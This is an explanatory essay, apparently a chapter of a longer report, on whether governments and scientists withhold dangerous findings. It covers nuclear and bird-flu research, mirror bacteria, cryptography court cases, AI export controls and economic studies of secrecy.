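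The need to know how to design a bomb soon became an even weaker barrier, as three young physicists showed in the 1960s by designing one from public sources in the Nth Country Experiment. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Scarce material can't explain all of that gap, because treaties and American promises of protection also discouraged countries that could have afforded the plants to make it. But the need for material also makes treaties easier to enforce, because inspectors can measure uranium and look for factories but have no way to count ideas.

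Some secrets did help keep bomb material scarce. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, copied designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Pakistan used them for its own bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Secrecy about centrifuges probably mattered more than secrecy about bomb theory, because it made the most expensive step harder. Even with the technology, Khan's buyers needed years and large factories, and some never built a weapon.

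### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

A dangerous virus can be made without an enrichment plant, and it replicates once it escapes. Virus researchers faced this problem in 2011 with H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether that could change. The groups used different methods, but each found that a handful of mutations was enough to produce a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use because they catch flu much as people do. The ferrets that caught these viruses through the air survived, which the first alarming reports did not make clear. Nobody knows for certain how the viruses would behave in people.

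In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It had never made such a request before. The board could not order anyone to comply, and its plan depended on getting the missing details to health officials and scientists who needed them. Officials could not find a practical way to do this, partly because of export controls and freedom-of-information law.

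Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication. They thought countries with infected poultry should know which mutations to look for. In March the American board saw revised manuscripts and new information, and changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal, because European rules on dual-use technology covered H5N1. Joseph Meyer had made a similar argument about cryptography in 1977, but without official backing. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. Two years later an appeal court set that judgment aside because Fouchier already had the licence, so it remained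 unsettled whether he had needed one.

Laboratories have since used lists of worrying mutations to assess new strains of bird flu. This is a benefit, though such lists contain less than a full account of how to produce the virus. No one is known to have misused the papers. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people have the skill and motive to try, and a failed attempt would probably stay hidden.

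### Funding pauses and horsepox

Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days but resumed a year later. Shortly afterward, the government issued new rules on research with H5N1 and other pathogens, which Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported in February 2013.

The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories. It stopped funding experiments that might make flu or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. These are called "gain-of-function" experiments because they give a pathogen new properties. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that officials replaced the pause in December 2017 with an extra review for grants.

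A pause on funding avoids the argument over publication, because researchers who never do an experiment have no results to withhold. But it affects only researchers who depend on that funding. In January 2018 David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta described how they had recreated horsepox from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The work cost about $100,000 and was paid for by an American drug company. The researchers hoped it would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine.

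Horsepox no longer seems to exist in nature, and it is not known to be a serious danger to people. But it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century before vaccination eradicated it. Critics said the paper would make it easier to bring smallpox back. Evans replied that he had proved something experts already suspected, and that governments should prepare for it.

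Evans's argument supports announcing the result better than publishing the method. News of the work, public since the summer of 2017, was enough to warn governments and companies that sell DNA. The detailed account was useful mainly to other laboratories, whatever their intentions. However, many governments keep stocks of smallpox vaccine, a defence they would lack against an altered flu virus. They would still have to distribute the vaccine to populations that have mostly gone without vaccination since the 1970s.

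### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to researchers who hoped to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

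Some of those researchers later joined a public warning against the idea. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (December 2024) argued that immune systems might largely fail to respond to mirror bacteria, because immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that normally infect bacteria couldn't infect them either. The 38 scientists, most of whom had started out sceptical, could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

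Adamala and colleagues also considered defences. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some places, but no one could spread them through every ecosystem fast enough. The group concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms and that funders should not fund attempts to do so. They wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue because these may make useful drugs.

Publishing the warning was risky because it drew attention to a possible weapon, and the group also released a long technical report on how feasible the work was. But they thought mirror life was at least ten years away and would require large investments, so hardly any reader could act on the information. Those most likely to make a mirror bacterium were well-meaning scientists like themselves, and a warning could be enough to stop them. Katarzyna Adamala, who had once worked towards mirror cells, told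 Scientific American that she could list the steps needed to build one. By contrast, Szilard had only weeks in 1939 to persuade people whose experiments were almost finished, and the result they were about to publish was itself dangerous.

The warning seems to have worked so far, although nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported that no research group was known to be trying. He also quoted the United Nations' scientific advisers, who cautioned in March 2026 that the ability to build one was growing and that falling costs could lead a wider range of people to try. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that it could become possible in 10 to 30 years. According to an article for Think Global Health, scientists' restraint won't be enough by then and governments need lasting rules.

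Adamala and colleagues wanted defensive research, such as work on detection methods, to be open and international so that countries would trust it. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror life. Researchers can publish work like this without showing how to make the organism.

### US policy in late 2026

The United States has moved from reviewing dangerous biological research to refusing to fund it. The 2024 rules required extra scrutiny, especially for work on extinct pathogens. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the rules an A minus in *The New York Times* (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend such work and write a stricter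 policy. The Congressional Research Service noted that he also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had left out.

The United States Government (2026) issued a new policy on 20 July that forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent. Research meets this definition if it produces one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one, and the outcome could seriously harm society. The ban covers mirror organisms. An independent board must review any project that might produce one of the outcomes before an agency can fund it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

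The policy leaves publication decisions almost entirely to scientists and journals. It advises editors to consider stricter review for worrying manuscripts but does not require it. However, its definition of serious harm can include an information hazard, so officials could refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what the paper would reveal. Purely computational research stays legal to fund unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. The ban does not yet cover private research.

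Scientists don't yet know how strict the policy will be. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thought agencies could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Agencies have until 17 November 2026 (120 days) to issue guidance under one part of the policy and until 16 January 2027 (180 days) under another. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, told researchers how the agency would begin to carry out the policy. Projects suspended under the 2025 order stay on hold until the guidance and the review board are in place.

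The delay has interrupted useful research. According to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, that the government should invest in safer laboratories instead of banning research that helps to detect and treat disease.

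The policy also moves power towards the White House, which must approve every agency's plan for carrying it out. Security agencies can give the review board information that outsiders may never see. But the board must name its members and report its recommendations each year, and scientists with private money can still work and publish. The policy therefore gives the government much less control than the Atomic Energy Commission had. For a university laboratory that depends on federal grants, though, losing funding may amount to a ban.

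### How both fields differ from cryptography

A discovery's danger depends heavily on whether defenders have an answer to it and whether attackers can get what they need.

| Danger | Does a defence exist? | Are materials scarce? | Does publication speed the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak cipher | Yes, users can replace it, though old versions may linger for years | No, computers are everywhere | Usually, because outsiders can confirm the weakness and press for a replacement |
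| An atomic bomb | No reliable one | Yes, enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make | Hardly, though citizens learn enough to debate policy |
| A flu virus that spreads more easily | Partly, but a new vaccine takes months | Less so, though the work takes skill and a good laboratory | Sometimes, if laboratories learn which mutations to look for |
| A recreated smallpox virus | Yes, but most people are unvaccinated | Less so, though DNA suppliers can refuse orders | A little, and mostly through the news that it is possible |
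| A mirror bacterium | No adequate one | Yes, for now | It can help to stop anyone from making one |

In cryptography, people who use a code can act on a published weakness, so keeping it secret often leaves them exposed. In nuclear physics, a better neutron measurement was no use to an ordinary reader but could save a government months of work. Withholding it made sense in 1940, even though the secret couldn't last. The 1946 Act covered far more than such measurements, and it also gave the Commission a way to hide its mistakes.

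In virus research, the same detail can help both a vaccine laboratory and someone who wants to cause an outbreak. The materials are easier to obtain than uranium, so a detailed method can matter more. Withholding the method is easiest to justify when few defenders need it and no vaccine is ready. Warnings, lists of mutations and detection methods are usually safer to publish, because defenders can use them without knowing how to make the virus.

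Controls on materials can also reduce the need for secrecy. Nuclear inspectors look for enrichment plants, and companies that sell DNA can check their customers' orders. Such controls are harder to apply to codebreaking, which can usually be done on computers that wouldn't attract an inspector's attention.

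## What law allows a state to forbid

The American government's 2026 policy on dangerous biology controls funding and leaves publication to scientists and journals. A direct ban on publishing would have to overcome the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts presume that any prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication, is unconstitutional, and the government has to prove otherwise. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court allowed for a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the location of troops in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Two of the justices wrote that the government must show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

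### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later a judge decided that a magazine article met that standard. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, had asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to explain how hydrogen bombs work. In February 1979 its editors sent his article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check the technical details. The officials replied that much of it was secret under the Atomic Energy Act, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine's lawyer said *The Progressive* would print the article unless a court promptly stopped it.

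On 9 March 1979, Robert Warren, a federal judge, temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article. His full ruling on 26 March, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), barred the magazine from disclosing the article's secret technical parts until the case ended, but allowed it to publish the rest.

The magazine argued that anyone diligent could find the same information in public sources. Warren read statements from experts on both sides and concluded that some of the essential concepts had never appeared in print. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might save a medium-sized country from wasting time on designs that don't work. He added that people can miss even basic ideas, as French physicists did in the late 1930s when they left part of the chain reaction out of their equation and nobody noticed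 for about a year. Twenty-six years after the first American test, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb.

Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically allows a court to stop such disclosures. The government had no such law to rely on in the Pentagon Papers case. Finally, he reasoned that a later court could correct the error if he wrongly banned the article, but that wrongly allowing it might result in a nuclear war.

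This last argument ignores how likely a disaster is, so it would justify banning almost anything if officials predicted a terrible enough one. Warren had turned down a proposal to appoint his own panel of experts, who might have helped him judge that likelihood.

In June the magazine presented new evidence. Two government reports on the bomb had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed the essential secret. Warren kept the ban in place. He reasoned that officials had declassified the reports by mistake and removed them once they noticed, and that nobody could tell whether foreign agents had read them. In his view, information could therefore remain legally secret even though any visitor to the library could have read it. Someone estimating how much harm the article would add would have given more weight to the reports'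 public availability.

The ban ended in September after another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied the subject as an amateur. The Justice Department gave up the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. An appeal court cancelled the injunction on 28 September, and the magazine printed Morland's article unchanged, according to The Progressive's *The 'secret' revealed*. The case had cost the magazine at least $150,000.

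No higher court ever ruled on Warren's reasoning, so other judges don't have to follow it. A government that wanted to stop an AI paper would also lack his main legal support, because Congress has passed no law that makes AI findings secret from the moment someone makes them. The government would have to show that the danger was direct and immediate. A working method for reading the world's bank traffic might meet that test, but a paper on how to train models more cheaply almost certainly wouldn't.

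### Licences for cryptography papers

A government can also restrain publication by requiring a licence, since the author cannot publish until an official approves. The arms-export rules that Joseph Meyer cited in his 1977 letter worked this way. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel examined them for President Carter's science adviser. Its opinion, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, concluded that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptographic ideas because they lacked meaningful safeguards for authors. The opinion concerned scientists who worked without government money or supervision.

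The office explained the limits of this protection in 1981 and repeated them in *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (Office of Legal Counsel, 1984). The government could require a licence from a company that helped a foreign firm develop sensitive technology. But unless there was a grave and immediate threat, it couldn't require one from a university lecturer, or from an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home, just because a listener might take the information abroad. Once information was public, the office couldn't think of any circumstances in which the government could constitutionally restrict its export.

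These opinions dealt with requiring permission before publication. Another 1981 opinion, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, noted that a law punishing people afterwards could cover far more. A researcher may therefore be free to publish a paper without permission and still face prosecution for it. When the government dropped the *Progressive* case, it said it would look into criminal charges.

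The 1978 opinion was also only internal advice. As Pierce pointed out, it bound nobody, and the State Department didn't always act on it. In the early 1990s the department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish a paper on encryption.

### Source code as speech

Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The government controlled exports of encryption but not of hash functions, which turn any input into a short fixed-length output. Snuffle made a political point by showing how to build an encryption system from a hash function. The State Department wanted him to get licences for the program, his paper about it and a set of instructions in English. After he sued in 1995, it decided that he could publish the paper without a licence.

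In May 1999 a three-judge appeals panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, wrote that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. Source code was therefore speech, even though a computer could also run it after translation. The panel struck down the licensing rules because they left everything to officials' discretion. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer a case to the president, who had no deadline, and an author who was refused couldn't go to court.

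Later courts can't rely on this opinion as a precedent, because in September 1999 the full court agreed to rehear the case and Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the panel's ruling. The government relaxed the rules before the new hearing. Bernstein argued that they were still too strict, but a government lawyer promised that officials wouldn't enforce several of them against researchers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the trial judge ended the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to sue over. He had got most of what he wanted, but the case left no lasting ruling that other researchers could use.

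Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that four of the five programs he submitted would need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code. But he also wrote that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it, and that national security can sometimes outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would directly reduce it, which is easier than meeting the Pentagon Papers test. Martin sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid. His ruling still stands, but it binds federal courts in only four states.

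Neither case settles how the First Amendment applies to AI models. Fletcher expressly gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Model weights look more like object code than source code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them directly. A paper explaining how a developer trained the model is much closer to ordinary scientific speech. The government also never argued in Bernstein's case that publishing Snuffle would put the country in immediate danger, so the judges didn't have to consider that.

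### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the NSA had silenced Davida and Nicolai in 1978, gives inventors much less protection. It works in four steps:

1. An inventor applies for a patent. If the application falls in a field on a list supplied by the defence agencies, the Patent Office sends it to them.
2. An agency forms the opinion that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The law assigns this judgement to the head of the agency, but in practice junior officials often make it.
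3. The Patent Office must issue the order. It can object that the invention is already public, but it can't refuse.
4. The order stays in force, with yearly renewals, until the agency asks the Patent Office to lift it.

The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, and that none had tested the Invention Secrecy Act against the First Amendment. Because President Truman had declared a national emergency in 1950, agencies didn't have to review orders from that period until March 1979. In one case, the Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in 1970, but the secrecy order on their patent application remained until 1975.

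The Act entitles inventors to compensation, but few have received any. The Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, although one military board had requested more than 41,000 orders. The department had denied ten claims and settled eight, five of them only after the inventors sued.

In 1950, a Navy lawyer explained why the government cares so much about patent applications. He said he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's special ship paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but the patent application for that paint was "a book which tells the complete story". The same is roughly true of AI. Someone who uses a model through a website learns much less about how to build one than someone who reads the developer's methods.

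The number of orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the next 20 years. It had returned to about 6,000 by 2022, according to Patent Office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. Most of these orders probably cover work by the government and its contractors, who already expected to keep it secret.

An inventor can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. American law also allows an inventor to publish first and apply within a year, although most other countries would then refuse a patent. The Act is therefore a serious threat to a small company that depends on patents, but only a minor one to an academic who wants to publish or an AI company that keeps its methods secret.

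### Fundamental research

According to the National Research Council, the National Academy of Sciences warned in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and weaken American technology enough to harm national security. President Reagan largely adopted this view in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If such research needs protection, the government should classify it. Otherwise, agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report federally funded fundamental research unless a statute provides for it.

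The directive gives universities a clear rule to cite when an official asks for an informal delay. But it is only a presidential policy, so another president could replace it without asking Congress. It also allows the government to classify research it pays for.

The Commerce Department's export rules contain similar protections. They exclude published information and also fundamental research, as long as the researchers intend to publish and haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. In 1999 these exclusions didn't apply to encryption software, which is partly why Bernstein had to go to court. The government later extended them to most published encryption code.

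These exclusions protect open publication better than selective sharing. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous method from the public but wants to send it to trusted experts abroad may need an export licence. It may even need one to show the method to a foreign colleague in its own building, because the rules can treat that as an export to the colleague's country. The plan for the bird flu papers ran into this problem in 2012, and coordinated disclosure across borders could too.

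### Export controls on AI

In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to control some AI models directly through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The framework exempted models with open weights and closed models less capable than the best open one. Developers could therefore escape the control by publishing their weights, and each stronger open model would have exempted more closed ones. The department wanted to stop the theft and transfer of secret weights, and it had little hope of recalling public ones.

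In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The general export rules remained in place, but they don't cover published papers and weights. Unpublished technical information can still require a licence, depending on its subject, its destination and what the recipient will do with it. The department also warned companies that they might need a licence to supply advanced chips or computing power for training models if they knew the models would help to make weapons of mass destruction or support certain foreign militaries.

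China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

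An exemption for work that is already public doesn't necessarily protect the first person who publishes it. The American rules also exempt a manuscript that an author submits to a journal for publication. If the final Chinese rules don't do the same, officials could block the first release of a new method. Chinese courts can't strike down a law as unconstitutional, so a researcher there couldn't bring a case like Bernstein's.

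### Pressure without a ban

Governments can often get what they want by attaching conditions to something researchers need. The National Science Foundation did this in the 1980s with its grants to Adleman and Rivest. American courts let the government choose which research to fund, but they have set some limits on what it can demand in return. In 1991, for example, a federal court ruled that the National Institutes of Health couldn't make Stanford get official approval before discussing preliminary results of research on an artificial heart. Stanford had refused the condition, and the agency had given the contract to someone else.

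The government has much more power over what people publish if they hold security clearances. They usually promise to submit later writing on related subjects for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced such a promise against a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission. He lost his earnings from it, even though the government didn't claim in the case that the book contained any secrets. If an AI company's best researchers accept clearances to discuss threats with intelligence agencies, officials may gain a lasting say over what those researchers publish.

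The government can also use its buying power. Almost everyone who sent NIST written comments on the Clipper chip's encryption standard opposed it. The government adopted the standard anyway, and in 1995 the Defense Department required any company that wanted its contract for 750,000 devices to follow a related design.

The Pentagon went further with Anthropic, designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label it can use to keep a supplier's products out of military systems. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its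 Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026).

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that the appeal court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech. The appeal court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

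The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and nobody had tried to stop Anthropic from publishing. But officials could threaten the same penalty against a company that published a finding they wanted to keep secret. The California ruling gives such a company a good argument against the penalty, but the appeals court's decision suggests that judges may defer to officials who describe it as a security measure.

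### Who could resist, and how

| Measure | What a university could do | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Court order against a paper | Make the government prove direct and immediate harm | The same, usually with more money for lawyers |
| Export licence | Publish openly, and refuse sponsors who want secrecy | Publish openly, or get a licence to share secret work with foreigners |
| Secrecy order | Publish before applying for a patent | Publish first, or never apply |
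| Grant condition | Refuse the money, or sue if the condition goes too far | Use its own money |
| Review tied to a security clearance | Keep open research separate from secret work | The same, though its few top experts may be needed for both |
| Loss of government business | Rely on other sources of income, if it has them | Sue for retaliation, or rely on other customers |

Using these rights can be slow and expensive. *The Progressive* described the financial effect of its case as "catastrophic", and Bernstein spent eight years in court. A large AI company can afford a lawsuit more easily than a magazine or a student can, but it has more to lose, since the government may be its customer and may decide which products it can export. Officials may therefore not need to give an order. If a company agrees to a request, such as the NSA's proposals to AI companies in 2026, there is no order for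 a court to overturn.

A company may also welcome an official reason to keep its methods from competitors. The First Amendment protects people who want to publish, but only a law compelling disclosure could give the public a right to see what a company and the government have agreed to withhold.

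## Statistical studies and experiments on withheld knowledge

The US Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War, then cancelled nearly all of them on one day. Hardly anyone fought these orders in public, so they give a more representative picture of secrecy than the famous court cases do. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used them to measure what secrecy hid and what was lost because of it. Other economists have compared scientists who lost or gained access to research with scientists whose access didn't change. A few experiments have tested whether outsiders can work out a withheld finding for themselves.

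### Wartime secrecy orders

In July 1940, Congress gave the Patent Office the power to order inventors to keep their inventions secret, and inventors had no way to appeal. The office issued secrecy orders on about one in 25 wartime patent applications, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. The orders were most common in fields such as radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography. On 30 November 1945, the office lifted them all at once, except for a few hundred, which mostly concerned atomic energy.

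To find out whether the inventions had stayed hidden, Gross listed 1,143 words that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. He then tracked how often each word appeared between 1935 and 1955 in other patents and in the books that Google has scanned. Until 1945, use of the words from secret patents followed the same trend as use of the other words. In 1945, the words from secret patents suddenly became more common, and they stayed that way for at least ten years. In the books, words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but decided not to make secret showed no such jump.

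The orders therefore seem to have kept inventions out of print, but this doesn't mean they kept them from the enemy, since a spy can steal a design without anyone writing about it. Gross also left out the patents of the atomic bomb project, where the best-known wartime leaks occurred. Other wartime security rules were in force too, so the orders may not explain the whole effect. The orders could also hide rediscoveries as well as leaks, since an American who independently thought of a secret invention and tried to patent it would probably have received an order too.

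Gross then measured how secrecy affected later inventors by counting the patents that cited the secret ones. Because the secrecy orders ended together, an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. He used this difference rather than comparing secret patents with ordinary ones because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, and those attract more citations anyway.

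Among secret patents from inventors outside the government's wartime research programme, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after Gross adjusted for the trend among other patents in the same fields. He found no such effect for the programme's contractors, who could ask for permission to show secret inventions to military suppliers. The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones. The gap then faded, so inventors seem to have lost a few years of improvements but not to have forgotten the inventions permanently.

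The orders also changed what companies worked on. Gross compared companies whose wartime patent applications in a field were all made secret with companies that had almost none made secret. Between the early 1930s and the five years after the war, the first group's chance of patenting anything in that field fell by about 27 percentage points more than the second group's. For companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the difference was 67 points. Some companies may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large companies can make that switch more easily and the effect was stronger among small ones.

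Customers also had to wait longer for inventions that were kept secret. Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly.

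The harm the orders did to the country as a whole is much harder to estimate. The fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and Gross had no similar fields untouched by the orders to compare them with. A company that lost a market to secrecy may also have left room for a competitor with a different product.

### Losing and gaining access to research

The First World War cut scientists off from foreign research on a far larger scale. It divided them into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their Central colleagues. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger follow the effects up to 1926.

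It is usually difficult to tell whether reading excellent research makes scientists productive because, as the three economists explain in a column for VoxEU, highly productive scientists often belong to networks whose members cite each other. The war broke those networks for reasons unrelated to anyone's talent. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* therefore compares scientists who had relied on the best recent work from abroad with those who had relied on the best recent work from their own side.

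Iaria and colleagues found that after 1914, scientists cited recent foreign research less, and the titles of papers from different countries became less alike. Scientists who had depended on foreign work became less productive than the comparison group. They introduced fewer new scientific words, and fewer of their new words later appeared in patents. The drop in productivity was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

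A rule that withholds only a few papers could therefore do disproportionate damage if those papers are among the best in the field. But the war stopped conferences and visits as well as journals, in every subject, harmless or dangerous. The comparison also assumes that the war otherwise affected both groups equally. If the fields that depended on foreign work lost more of their young researchers to the army, for instance, the study would overstate the damage caused by missing papers.

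In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) studied what happened when scientists gained easier access to a research tool. Patents and licence terms had made it difficult for American academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. In the late 1990s, the National Institutes of Health signed agreements that eased these restrictions for some kinds of mice but not others. The researchers linked each kind of mouse to the paper that first described it, then compared how much follow-on research used each group before and after the agreements.

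This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the newly opened mice went from 10 papers a year to 16, while the others went from 10 to 12. Judging by the others, the newly opened mice would have gained 2 papers anyway, so the estimated effect of openness is 4 extra papers a year.

Murray and colleagues found a significant increase in research using the newly opened mice, much of it in new directions. According to the published version, more new researchers entered the field, and scientists didn't create fewer new kinds of mice. The last result is evidence against a common argument for restrictions, that nobody will invest in a discovery others can freely use.

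Anyone could read the papers on these mice before the agreements, so the study measures the value of permission to use a research tool. That is closer to the question of structured access than to publication. An AI company that describes a model in detail but forbids outsiders to experiment on it might hold back research in a similar way. The mice weren't dangerous, though, so the study doesn't show how the benefit of access compares with the harm it could cause.

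### Disclosing software flaws

Publishing a software flaw can put pressure on the company to fix it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, measured this with records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, an American centre that receives reports of flaws and passes them on to software makers. They estimated that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies also fixed severe flaws faster, and makers of open-source software were quicker than makers of closed software.

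A faster patch doesn't necessarily make users safer. Suppose a company would take 60 days to fix a flaw that only it and the finder knew about. Immediate disclosure might cut this to 31 days, but attackers would know about the flaw for all 31. Disclosure is worthwhile if many attackers would have found the flaw anyway, and studies of rediscovery suggest that the likelihood of this varies a good deal between programs. It is less attractive if the flaw is obscure and easy to exploit once disclosed.

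Disclosure was not random, so the disclosed flaws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how fast companies fixed them. The records are at least 20 years old. Since then, companies have gained more practice at releasing patches, and attackers can now use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

### Designing a bomb from public sources

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether a few capable physicists could design a credible atomic bomb without secret information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) explains that officials wanted to know how many more countries might get the bomb, and the project became known as the Nth Country Experiment.

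Three young physicists, Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden, worked on the design using published work on explosives, a 1960 report by the National Planning Association and unclassified documents in Livermore's library. By late 1965 they had sketched a bomb that uses explosives to crush a ball of plutonium, the harder of the two basic designs. The National Security Archive, a private group that publishes declassified documents, reprinted a State Department notice about the work in *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment*. According to the notice, the result was "workable" and the three had worked on it part-time for about three years. An earlier Archive account puts the total effort at three person-years.

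The physicists considered their final design "credible without a test". Dobson and Selden later told journalists that it would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Outsiders can't check this. The laboratory's own *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (ed. Frank, 1967) includes a critique by two other scientists, but the government has blacked out so much of the report that the Nuclear Museum regards the experiment's success as undetermined.

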